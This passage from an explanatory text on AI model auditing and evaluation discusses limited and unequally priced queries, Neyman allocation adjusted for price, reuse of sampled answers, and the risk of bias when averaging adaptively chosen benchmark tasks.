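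Sometimes the number of queries is limited. Hartmann and colleagues point out that large audits can conflict with the EU's data protection law, which requires organisations to minimise the personal data they process. If an auditor may send only 1,000 records, stratified sampling cannot reach the 0.02 tolerance on the biographies. But a rule that favours unusual records may select the people who are easiest to identify, so sending fewer records does not always protect privacy better.

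Providers can also cut off access. Johnson and Helm had planned to try other models for summarising the runs, but one provider banned their account on suspicion of *distillation* (training a model on another model's outputs).

### Queries with different prices

When queries differ in price, the investigator can divide each candidate's score by its price. Suppose one query offers 0.20 bits of information for $4 and another offers 0.08 bits for $0.50. The cheaper query provides 0.16 bits per dollar and the other only 0.05, so the cheaper one goes first.

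This rule can fail near the end of the budget. If the investigator has $4 left and these are the only two candidates, buying the cheaper one leaves too little for the other, and the investigator gains 0.08 bits instead of 0.20. Before spending the last of the money, the investigator should check whether a single expensive query would yield more information than all the remaining cheap ones combined.

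*Measure Less, Know More* (2026) tested a related approach in which a learner pays to reveal pictures of handwritten digits one pixel at a time. Penalizing price during training lowered the average cost of the first ten pixels from 0.89 to 0.56 units. The penalty improved accuracy at small budgets but not at large ones.

To estimate an average as precisely as possible on a fixed budget, divide each group's share under Neyman allocation by the *square root* of its price per query. If queries about one group cost four times as much, that group gets half as many queries as it otherwise would and takes twice the money. Dividing by the full price would leave too few queries in the expensive group.

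*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) studies which inputs to send to an expensive grader when a cheaper, less accurate one is available. The benefit of choosing inputs depends partly on whether the cheap grader is less reliable on some inputs than on others. If it is equally unreliable on all of them, no input is a better choice for the expensive grader than any other.

The price of querying an agent is often unknown until the run ends. Ndzomga found that costs per task on SWE-bench Verified ranged from $0.08 to $32.00, depending on the model and scaffold. An evaluator can estimate prices from earlier runs, but a new agent may take many more steps than expected.

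### Using the answers again

A random sample can be reused for several measurements. Each call to GPT-4.1-mini in the biography audit returned scores for all 28 occupations, so the same random sample could give at least rough estimates of the gap for many of them. BAFA chose its queries to measure the gap for professors. If each occupation required 340 new queries, the total would be 9,520 queries and about $68 of GPU time.

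As in the credit example, a plain average of chosen queries can mislead. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Johnson and Helm found that the plain average of 20 random tasks differed from an agent's full score by 0.073, while the plain average of 20 chosen tasks differed by 0.132. The chosen tasks gave the better estimate only when combined with the statistical model used to select them.

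An adaptive search can also make two models harder to compare, because it may give each a different test. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on shorter evaluations, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) recommend keeping complete records of which questions each model received. They also find that random sampling can remain competitive when a new model differs greatly from the earlier ones that guided the selection. An evaluator who expects such a difference, or who wants to find out several things, may do better to use the selection budget for more random queries.
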